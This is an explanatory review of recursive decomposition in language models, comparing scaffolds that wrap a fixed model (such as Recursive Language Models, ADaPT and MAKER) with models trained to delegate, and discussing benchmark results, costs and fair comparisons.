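# Recursive decomposition in language models: scaffolds around a fixed model versus trained delegation

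## What is the difference between wrapping recursion around a model and training it in?

Recursive decomposition is a way of running a language model on a task that is too long or too hard for one attempt. The system splits the task into subtasks, gives each one to a fresh instance of the model and combines the results. Any instance may split its own subtask again. Engineers can wrap a fixed model in a program that does the splitting or lets the model do it. Or they can train the model to delegate by running it inside such a program many times and adjusting the model according to how the runs turn out, so that it learns when and how to split a task.

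### Calls, scaffolds and trees

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the input text and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. One round of input and output is a model call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so everything it should take into account must be in the input. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account in one call.

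Any task that takes more than one model call needs a program around the model, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the "harness". *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the code that determines what to store, retrieve and show to the model. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as the instructions, the tool descriptions, context management, the code that reads the model's output and carries out its commands, and the stopping rule. *WHALE* writes a system's expected score as J(θ, h), so a benchmark score always depends on both the model's weights θ and the scaffold h.

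An agent is a model that a scaffold calls in a loop. Usually the scaffold appends each action and its result to a history and sends the whole history back with the next call. Without recursion, a single agent does the entire task this way. Recursion takes one more tool, which *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) supplies as a function named `launch_subagent`. The model calls this function from the code it writes. The function starts a new instance of the same model with a stated goal and an empty history, then returns that instance's answer to the caller. The instance that holds the original task is the root agent, the instances below it are sub-agents, and together they form the execution tree. Recursion depth is the number of levels of delegation below the root, so at depth 1 the sub-agents cannot delegate. The scaffold caps the depth and the number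 of steps each instance may take, because otherwise a run might never end.

### Two ways of changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples by adjusting its weights so that each next token of an example becomes more probable. For delegation, each example is a record of a run in which an agent split a task well. The record can come from a person, a stronger model or the model itself. For instance, Kim and colleagues had a model attempt each problem eight times, then trained it on the attempts that an automatic checker accepted. Supervised fine-tuning is simple and stable, but it needs good examples to start from.

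Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. This is awkward with a tree of sub-agents, because the whole tree has to run before there is a score, and it is hard to tell from the final answer's score which of thirty sub-agents did its part well.

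A fixed model here means one whose weights were not updated for the scaffold it runs in, however much training it had before. Trained delegation is delegation by a model whose weights were updated on runs in which it could hand out subtasks. Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two a commercial product uses. In a table of recursive systems, Gandhi and colleagues entered a question mark for whether the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex had been trained this way with reinforcement learning.

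### Why split a task at all

Gandhi and colleagues give three reasons to delegate. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window, so the tree can work through more text than one call could hold. Each subtask is easier than the full task. Independent subtasks can also run at the same time, though how often they do depends on the task. In their crafting game, 83.9% of delegations ran concurrently, compared with 1.6% in their web-research task, where each search depends on the last answer.

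Fresh contexts also reduce the number of tokens read. A single agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each of 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens in total, because it rereads the history on every call. If ten sub-agents take ten steps each, they read about 550,000 tokens in total. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

The more serious worry about a single agent is accuracy. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p^t*. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the length at which the success rate falls to *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. Splitting the task does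 not by itself improve these odds, since the same steps still have to go right somewhere in the tree. It helps if something checks the parts, or if *p* falls as the history grows, since each part can have a shorter history.

Sinha and colleagues found that *p* does fall, at least in some models. They gave each model a dictionary of words and numbers and asked it to keep a running sum, one word per turn, so the task required no planning. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half its runs contained an error. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in a model's earlier turns, the less accurate it was at turn 100. This happened even with very large models, but not with "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

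Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) also found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) suggest in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a long, tangled history is unlike the prompts the model met in training, whereas a short subtask resembles them. But Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Benchmarking the Residual* that success may also fall on longer tasks because ordinary errors compound or because the steps are harder. Of these causes, only harm from the accumulated history is a reason to want a fresh context.

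For recent models, that harm may be smaller than the 2025 results suggest. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test that added extra puzzles to GPT-5.5's prompt, lengthening it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference within the noise. However, the added puzzles were harmless filler, so the result may not apply to an agent's own history, which is full of false starts.

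Shortening the history has risks as well. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models and found that failure rose with the number of steps rather than the length of the context, and that trimming the context made the decline steeper. *T1* (2026), an account of training an agent for terminal work, describes a fault that made 98.3% of full-history summaries fail. With only part of their history left, the agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. However, *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy when the scaffold compacts their history often. A scaffold can therefore keep the context short without delegation, but the results depend on what it carries over. Delegation has the same limitation, because a sub-agent starts with only the context its parent passes to it.

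### A bookshelf, decision by decision

Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game takes after Minecraft, and Minecraft's own recipes make a small example. The target is one bookshelf, which takes six planks and three books. One log yields four planks. A book takes three sheets of paper and one piece of leather, and three sugar canes yield three sheets. The inventory holds two logs, nine sugar canes and three pieces of leather. A full decomposition gives this tree, of depth 2:

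- Root agent: one bookshelf
  - Sub-agent A: six planks, from two logs
  - Sub-agent B: three books, from nine sheets of paper and three pieces of leather
    - Sub-agent C: nine sheets of paper, from nine sugar canes

The root agent must decide whether and where to split the task, what to tell each sub-agent, whether to trust each answer, and how to combine the answers. Sub-agent B must make the same decisions for the books.

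This task hardly needs splitting, since a handful of crafting commands completes it. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in work with many tools, instructs its agents to delegate a subtask only if it needs more than one reasoning step or more than one tool call in sequence, and only if it produces a result that can be checked separately. Once the recipes are known, that rule eliminates sub-agents A and C and leaves only the books to delegate.

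Where a task is split matters because sub-agents in this game share one inventory. Planks and books use different materials, so the sub-agents making them won't need the same supplies. If books also needed wood, two sub-agents running at once could each plan to use the same logs.

It is easy to instruct a sub-agent badly. "Make planks" gives no number, so a sub-agent that turns one log into four planks has done as asked, even if more were needed. Gandhi and colleagues' function takes the items and their counts, a budget of steps (their prompt suggests eight to ten per level of crafting) and an optional note on context. *SwarmBench* (2026), which grades models as managers of other models, checks whether a delegated task is "concrete, bounded, and actionable".

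To decide whether to trust a sub-agent, the root agent can open the inventory and count the planks, but it has no such check on research into a company's history. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parent writes a list of weighted success criteria before the sub-agent starts, so that the criteria can't be fitted to the result. A finished subtask scores the weighted sum of its marks, and an unfinished one scores zero.

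Combining the answers takes one more crafting command. In a research task, combining them would mean reconciling reports that overlap or contradict each other, which can be harder than any of the subtasks.

### Five designs

Five designs differ in who makes these decisions, and in where the skill to make them comes from.

(a) A person writes the decomposition and the model fills in the steps. For the bookshelf, a programmer would write code that looks up the recipe, calls the model once for each missing ingredient and then issues the last command. Zhang and colleagues count Least-to-Most Prompting and Decomposed Prompting, both from 2023, among the early examples. In these, fixed models handled harder and longer problems when each call dealt with one isolated subtask.

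(b) An unchanged model chooses how to split the task. The scaffold supplies a function for starting sub-agents and some advice on using it, and the model makes all five decisions without having been trained to make them. Recursive Language Models started out this way. They keep a long input in a variable and let the model write code that calls models on pieces of it.

(c) Software searches for a better scaffold while the weights stay fixed. In Lee and colleagues' method, a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of all earlier candidates and writes new ones, which the system then tests. A typical run goes through about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. On a text-classification task, the resulting scaffold beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points. A scaffold found this way may dictate how the task is split or leave that to the model. A standing objection is that the search itself uses up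 budget. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) cites work in which automatic search did not consistently beat plain repeated sampling when both had the same total budget, including what the search used.

(d) The model is trained inside the scaffold. Gandhi and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning at every level of the tree. Zhang and colleagues have trained one scaffold's model with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues combine (c) and (d), updating the weights and the scaffold in turn.

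(e) Training puts the procedure into the weights, and the scaffold is no longer used. For example, developers might collect successful runs from a scaffold and train the model to reach the same answers in one call. If the model still splits the problem, it does so in its reasoning text or without a visible trace. This loses two of the three benefits of decomposition, a fresh context for each part and sub-agents that run in parallel.

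Design (d) still uses a scaffold, so it is a mistake to contrast the two, as people often do. A model trained with Gandhi and colleagues' method still runs inside a code interpreter, calls `launch_subagent` and stops at a depth limit that a programmer chose. The dispute is over who or what makes the decisions (a programmer, a search procedure, an off-the-shelf model or a model taught to delegate). Only design (e) raises the question of whether there is a scaffold at all.

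### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison between any two of these designs has to use the same model, task, tools, total computation and step limits. Using the same model means starting from the same weights and, if the question is whether recursion helps, giving both sides comparable training. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, trained their single agent with reinforcement learning too. The tools have to match because giving a code interpreter to the recursive agent alone would make the comparison a test of the interpreter.

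Unequal computation is the main problem in these comparisons, because a tree of agents makes many more calls than a single agent, and extra calls help even without delegation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes tracking six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. It credits a multi-agent system with a gain only over a baseline that used at least as much of the resources being compared. In one data set from its audit, a debate among five agents scored 0.715, above the single-run average of 0.670 but below the 0.747 from a simple majority vote over the agents' first answers, before any debate. Across the studies in the audit, 53 of the 123 gains over a single pass disappeared against a baseline with repeated sampling. Much of this evidence concerns debate and discussion rather than delegation, so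 the lesson that applies to delegation is the need to account for resources.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, test something closer to delegation. They gave single agents and five multi-agent arrangements, two of which split the question into subtasks, equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that chain several facts together. Above the smallest budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. They argue that this is expected because the messages agents pass on, *M*, are made from everything the single agent can see, *C*, and so cannot hold more information about the right answer, *Y*, than *C* does: I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*). This argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. When it does not, splitting the question well can give better results, though a fresh context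 helps least on short questions like the ones Tran and Kiela used.

Which agent looks more efficient can depend on the unit of measurement. On the hard crafting tasks that both of Gandhi and colleagues' trained agents solved, the recursive agent took more steps than the single agent (694 against 252) and wrote more tokens (72,000 against 26,000). But it processed fewer tokens in total (1.2 million against 8.6 million) and finished sooner (73 seconds against 180). Nearly all of the single agent's 8.6 million tokens were history that it reread, which a cache could serve with little compute. Step limits also need careful comparison. In training, the single agent had 200 steps and the recursive agents had 25 per instance, so ten sub-agents had 250 between them.

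The right comparison also depends on the question. Testing whether recursion helps means comparing a recursive agent with a single agent that has had equivalent training. Testing whether training helps means comparing a trained and an untrained model in the same scaffold. Testing whether recursion and training help more together than separately requires all four combinations of with and without each.

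## How does recursion run on a model whose weights never change, and where does it go wrong?

Early systems of this kind date from 2023 and 2024, and each left less of the splitting to the program around the model. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed controller program that splits a task only after a direct attempt fails. The controller first prompts the model as an executor, which works through the task step by step and finishes by writing "task completed" or "task failed". After a failure, the controller prompts the model as a planner, which usually returns three to five subtasks, joined with AND if all must succeed or with OR if one success is enough. To find a mug, for example, the agent might search the countertop OR the cabinet. Each subtask then goes through the same procedure, down to a maximum depth.

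On TextCraft, a text game of Minecraft recipes, GPT-3.5 completed 19% of tasks as a single agent and 52% with ADaPT. A version that retried the whole task, with a comparable number of model calls, completed 15%, so extra attempts do not explain the difference. On recipes with three levels, success rose from 1.8% to 38.7%. ADaPT relies on the executor to judge whether it has succeeded. The executor did this well in these games, which describe the result of every action, but Prasad and colleagues suggest that tasks such as question answering may need an outside checker.

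*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) lets the model decide when to split a task. Whenever the model writes a certain marker, the scaffold pauses it, starts a new instance on the last line the model wrote, and pastes that instance's result back into the text. This raised GPT-3.5's score on TextCraft to 93.5%, and the small open model Llama-3-8b reached 92.0%, compared with 23.5% under ADaPT. However, every instance received a prompt with worked examples of good splits at several depths, so people still supplied part of the skill of splitting tasks.

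Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2024), in *ReDel*, removed the examples as well. Their root agent gets a delegation tool, and each sub-agent may delegate again. GPT-4o did better with the tool than alone on all three benchmarks by most measures, but they found two common mistakes in the logs. In "overcommitment", an agent attempts too much by itself, fills its context window and loses track of the task. In "undercommitment", an agent does no work and passes its whole task to a sub-agent, which may do the same until the run reaches the depth limit. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, they counted undercommitment in 44.8% of GPT-4o's runs and 17.7% of those by the weaker GPT-3.5. The counts are rough, since any run with two or fewer agents is classed as overcommitted, even if the task needed no more.

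### The Recursive Language Model, step by step

In these systems, an agent still has to read its input into its own context window. The Recursive Language Model (RLM) removes that requirement. According to Prime Intellect, a company that has adopted the method, Alex Zhang introduced it in a blog post in October 2025. The full account is by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, whose latest version dates from May 2026. A run goes as follows:

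1. The scaffold starts a Python interpreter that keeps its variables from one turn to the next. It stores the whole input in a variable named `context` and adds a function, `llm_query`, that sends text to a model and returns the answer.
2. The root agent receives instructions and a description of the variable, including its length, but not the long text itself.
3. The root agent writes code, for example to print the first 500 characters or search for a keyword. The scaffold runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it prints.
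4. The code can also cut the input into slices and call `llm_query` on each one, inside a loop if necessary. The answers go into new variables, and the root agent sees only what it chooses to print.
5. The root agent ends the run by writing an answer or by naming a variable that holds one.

This combines context offloading with delegation. *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* (2026) describes it as two pools of context, one in the model's window and one in the coding environment, with the model selecting what moves from the environment into the window.

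At recursion depth 1, a sub-agent is a single model call with no interpreter. At greater depths, the root agent gets a second function, `rlm_query`, which starts a sub-agent that has its own interpreter and can itself delegate. Once a run reaches the maximum depth, `rlm_query` makes a plain model call instead.

An RLM differs from a system like ReDel mainly in making its calls inside code. An agent that must write out each delegated task can start only as many sub-agents as it has room to describe. An RLM can start one for every line of a file with a two-line loop, or one for every pair of lines with a nested loop. If the context window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, the root agent has about *K*/*c* turns. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens would allow 68 turns of 4,000 tokens each, and each turn could start any number of calls.

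One of the paper's recorded runs shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. The input was a list of 787 trivia questions, each with a date and the number of the user who asked it. The task was to list every pair of users who had both asked at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. The input did not give each question's type, so a model had to read them all. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, printed a few lines to learn the format, sent the questions to sub-agents in batches of 100 for labelling and stored the labels. Ordinary code then found 131 qualifying users and built the 8,515 pairs among them, a list that a model would struggle to write out without mistakes.

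By then the answer was in a variable, and the root agent only had to return it. It tried, but the scaffold did not accept the attempt. The agent then checked the pairs, printed statistics and repeated the labelling several times with new sub-agents. When the scaffold finally prompted it for an answer, it wrote a wrong one itself instead of returning the variable. Zhang and colleagues blame the failure on a prompt they had not tuned for this model and on the model's lack of training for the scaffold.

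### Results on four long-context tasks

The paper's main comparison uses four tasks, which differ in how much of the input matters. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from several of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, the model must give statistics about a 131,000-token list of unlabelled questions like the one above, so nearly every line matters. OOLONG-Pairs uses shorter lists of 32,000 tokens, but its questions are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length.

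The models were Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2025. GPT-5's sub-agents ran on the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The baselines included a direct call with the input in the prompt, an agent that summarises its context whenever the window fills up (compaction), and the open-source coding agent OpenCode, given the input as a file. Scores are percentages. Depth 0 means an RLM that cannot call sub-agents.

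| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | | | | |
| Direct call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
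| **Qwen3-Coder** | | | | |
| Direct call | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The direct calls score badly on the first two tasks largely because the input does not fit in the context window, so they are a weak baseline. OpenCode with a file is a better one, and with GPT-5 it slightly outscores the depth-1 RLM on both tasks. The RLM's clearest advantage is on OOLONG-Pairs, where no coding agent, including Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1, scored above 6.5%.

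Zhang and colleagues describe the RLM's cost as comparable to that of the other methods, which is fair for very long inputs. A BrowseComp-Plus question cost $0.99 on average at depth 1 with GPT-5, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75, if they fitted in its context window. But an OOLONG question cost $0.43 on average, about three times as much as a direct call, with a standard deviation of $0.85. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the mean. The runs were also slow because the researchers' code made the sub-calls one after another.

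### How much of the gain comes from the interpreter?

The depth-0 runs keep the interpreter and remove the sub-agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's score rises from 0 to 88.0 with the interpreter alone, and sub-agents add only 3.3 points. On CodeQA, sub-agents add four points, which is two questions out of 50. In both tasks the answer depends on a few passages, and a keyword search often finds them. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, which cost eight cents, GPT-5 searched 8.3 million tokens for words such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", found the right article, and used three sub-calls to extract and confirm a name.

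On OOLONG, by contrast, the interpreter alone lowers GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 36.0, and adding sub-agents raises it to 56.0. Simple code cannot tell whether a question asks for a person or a place, so without sub-agents the model used keyword rules. On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rises from 43.9 at depth 0 to 58.0 at depth 1. Extra spending cannot explain that rise, because the depth-0 runs cost more ($0.69 against $0.33). However, the sub-agents run on a cheaper model, so the dollar figures understate how many tokens they used.

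In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) conclude that recursion is not the main reason for the RLM's performance. The Apple team reran the RLM with and without sub-calls on three of the four tasks. Removing the sub-calls raised GPT-5's scores on CodeQA (from 59.5 to 65.2) and BrowseComp-Plus (from 86.0 to 89.7) but lowered its score on OOLONG (from 53.0 to 50.5), and it lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on all three. The team did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where deeper recursion had helped GPT-5 most.

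On CodeQA, Zhang and colleagues found that sub-calls helped GPT-5 and hurt Qwen3-Coder, while Alizadeh and colleagues found the reverse. These differences are two to five questions out of 50, so they may well be noise. On OOLONG, both teams found that sub-calls helped both models, but GPT-5 gained 20 points in one study and 2.5 in the other.

Alizadeh and colleagues also offer an alternative to recursion. Their method makes eight attempts in parallel, keeps the ones that reached the most common answer, and chooses among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With this method and no sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG, well above their ordinary RLM with sub-calls. But the comparison holds elapsed time equal rather than computation, and the RLM made only one attempt. The result shows that repeated sampling is a strong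 use of a budget, but it doesn't show that sub-agents are useless. Adding sub-calls to the sampling method raised OOLONG scores for both models and improved Qwen3-Coder's scores on all three tasks, including from 50.1 to 59.7 on BrowseComp-Plus.

A third comparison starts from an agent that already has code and files. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), the root agent writes a script that starts sub-agents with their own tools. On 199 OOLONG questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 81.36% in this scaffold, compared with a published 71.75% for the coding agent Codex with the same model. Codex can also run code, so the interpreter alone does not explain the gain, which might come from other differences between the scaffolds or from extra computation.

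In these experiments, the interpreter seems to account for most of the benefit when the task is to find something in a long input. Sub-agents matter when a model has to read and judge most of the lines. When the input fits in the context window, neither may be worth using. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the RLM often scored below a direct call on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens, and that it helped less with dialogues and documents than with code and structured data. Zhang and colleagues had found the RLM ahead of GPT-5 from about 16,000 tokens upwards, but on tasks chosen to test how performance falls as inputs get longer.

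### Deeper recursion and runaway calls

Further levels of delegation should help when the subtasks are themselves too large, as they did for GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3, although the test has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus from a second level but fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute its losses to syntax errors. Only the root agent writes code at depth 1, but at depth 2 the sub-agents write code too, and their errors also affect the answer.

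In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) found no benefit from a second level of recursion in two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On OOLONG, DeepSeek fell from 42.1% at depth 1 to 33.7% at depth 2, and Kimi from 60.0% to 55.0%. Wang ran only 20 questions once per setting, so these drops amount to one or two questions each. DeepSeek's direct calls scored 0% only because it explained its answers at length instead of using the required format, so that score is a poor baseline. Kimi's direct calls scored 86.6%, far above either RLM setting, on inputs of at most 65,536 tokens.

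Recursion made DeepSeek slower and less accurate at finding one phrase hidden in unrelated text. A direct call took 3.6 seconds with 100% accuracy, depth 1 took 89.3 seconds with 85%, and depth 2 took 344.5 seconds with 70%. Wang found several kinds of failure in the logs. In one depth-2 run, the system was asked for "magic numbers" mentioned in the text but answered with those of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. Some runs returned a line of Python instead of an answer, and others kept starting new calls to check results they already had.

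In theory, the power of recursion comes from depth. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the depth stays constant however large the problem gets, any problem recursion can solve can also be solved by managing a single context well, for example by summarising. If depth can grow with the problem, recursive models with a context of polynomial size can solve every problem in EXPTIME, the class solvable in exponential time, while a single ordinary chain of reasoning with the same context reaches only P, the class solvable in polynomial time. These results describe what a model could compute if it made every decision correctly, so they don't conflict with Wang's logs, where untrained models make poor decisions at depth 2.

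ADaPT gained from a second level of splitting, even with a model as weak as GPT-3.5. One likely reason is that its controller allows a split only after a direct attempt has failed, so easy subtasks never reach the second level. By contrast, an RLM's root agent may delegate at any time, and the standard prompt strongly encourages it to.

That encouragement affects models to different degrees. GPT-5 typically made around ten sub-calls for a simple task, whereas Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands, sometimes one per line, and Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning about cost to its prompt. They also found that the much smaller Qwen3-8B coded too poorly to do well in the scaffold, and that the first attempt at a decomposition had a large effect on the final score. Worked examples in the prompt improved both the coding and the first decomposition, even when the examples were unrelated to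 the task.

One remedy is to replace the loops that the model writes with fixed operations that the scaffold runs, such as applying one prompt to every item in a list. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) do this in *LCM* and compare it to programming's move from unrestricted jumps to structured loops. The model can no longer create its own pattern of calls, but the run is certain to end. With Claude Opus 4.6, their coding agent scored higher than Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens. The two agents also handle memory differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of restricting the loops.

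### The LongCoT-mini exercise

The tasks so far are difficult because their inputs are long, whereas LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark by Motwani and colleagues, is difficult because it requires long reasoning. Each problem links many subproblems that models can solve in isolation, with the answer to one feeding into others. The smaller and easier version, LongCoT-mini, has about 500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, logic and chess. Motwani and colleagues reported that an RLM usually did worse than the same model alone. They argued that splitting a long text differs from splitting a task, and that RLMs struggle when the dependencies between subproblems form a graph.

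Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, doubted this, since a program can describe a graph of dependencies as easily as a list. A day after the benchmark came out, the developer Raymond Weitekamp ran another implementation of the RLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised the model's total score from 13.0% to 45.4%. But nearly all of the successes came in logic, chess and chemistry, and it scored only 6.3% in mathematics and 4.0% in computer science.

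Zhang and Khattab tried GPT-5.2, the best model in the benchmark's own results, and found the same pattern. The total score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. The gains in logic and chess may have little to do with delegation, because a model with an interpreter can write a program that solves such puzzles directly.

Most of the failures examined in the run records came from brute-force code that the root agent wrote for a mathematics or computer science subproblem, which ran until it timed out or crashed the interpreter. At other times the root agent split the problem and started sub-agents, but it rarely checked their answers before using them.

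Zhang and Khattab then asked Claude Code to read the records overnight, write tips for avoiding these mistakes, and run the benchmark again. The total rose to 65.6%. They also tested a similar set of tips, without the instructions for sub-calls, on GPT-5.2 outside the scaffold. The later version of the RLM paper gives all four sets of scores, in percent:

| GPT-5.2 | Total | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
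|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Alone, with tips | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| In an RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| In an RLM, with tips | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The tips lowered the model's total score when it worked alone and raised it in the RLM. Zhang and Khattab conclude that even a model that knows the right decomposition has trouble carrying it out in a single chain of reasoning. They had revised the tips for the model alone more often than those for the RLM, so a lack of effort on the tips does not explain the result. Mathematics is an exception. With tips, the model scored higher there alone (37.0%) than in the RLM.

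The "tips" given to the root agent, which Zhang and colleagues print in full, are close to a complete algorithm, with sample code for most steps. They open with "Orchestrate; don't solve" and forbid the root agent to do any mathematics. In the first turn, the root agent must ask a sub-agent to turn the problem into a graph, with each subproblem copied word for word and its dependencies listed. It must then send out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, in parallel, and paste the verified earlier answers into each request. Before using a new answer, it must check it, either with a second sub-agent or by testing whether the value is plausible. If subproblems depend on each other in a circle, it must guess one value, work through the rest and try again if the result is inconsistent. It must assemble the final answer from stored values without recalculating anything.

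One interpretation is that GPT-5.2 could already decompose these problems. Its weights did not change as its score rose from 50.6% to 65.6%, so it already had everything it needed to follow the procedure. A language model also wrote the procedure, after reading the failed runs. Zhang and Khattab favour this interpretation and present the result as a case of their "mismanaged geniuses hypothesis", the idea that people underestimate models because they use them badly.

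The other reading is that the model had to be told how to delegate. Without the tips, it had the same functions but wrote brute-force code and trusted unchecked answers. The tips specified most of the root agent's delegation decisions in advance. They were written from records of runs on this benchmark, to fit its structure, and then tested on the same benchmark, so the score of 65.6% is weak evidence of how the model would do on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Part of the gain may also come from extra computation, since checking an answer with a second sub-agent means doing the work twice.

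The evidence fits both readings because they concern different abilities. GPT-5.2 could carry out a good decomposition but did not reliably choose one. Training might teach it to choose better. Zhang and Khattab suggest giving the model such tips while it generates the runs it will learn from, then gradually removing them.

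## What speaks for leaving the model fixed and building the decomposition by hand?

If a model can carry out a good decomposition but doesn't reliably choose one, engineers can make the choice themselves. They can write out every step in advance, or guide the model with rules and examples as it splits the work. Neither approach requires training data or access to the weights, so both work with commercial models that most people can only reach through an interface. People who build such systems also claim that they are more reliable, cheaper and easier to inspect.

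### Reliability over a million steps

Splitting a long task lets the scaffold check each part before an error in it spoils the rest. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that checks the parts by voting. MAKER plays Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

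MAKER gives each move to a fresh model call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The call returns one move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passes both to the call for the next move. The scaffold repeats each call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each call is right with probability *p* and, as a worst case, all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The winning side has *k* more votes in each, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1−*p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. The vote therefore picks the right move with probability

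1 / (1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)^*k*)

and the chance of a flawless run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. For *p* = 0.99 and 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a vote picks the wrong move | Chance of a flawless run | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.1 million |
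| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer and takes about a million more calls. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task 100 times as long needs a lead about one vote larger. This depends on giving each call a single move. A call that had to produce 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the right answer would rarely receive any votes.

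For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Its error rate was closer to one in a thousand than one in a hundred, so a lead of three votes was enough. The scaffold also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

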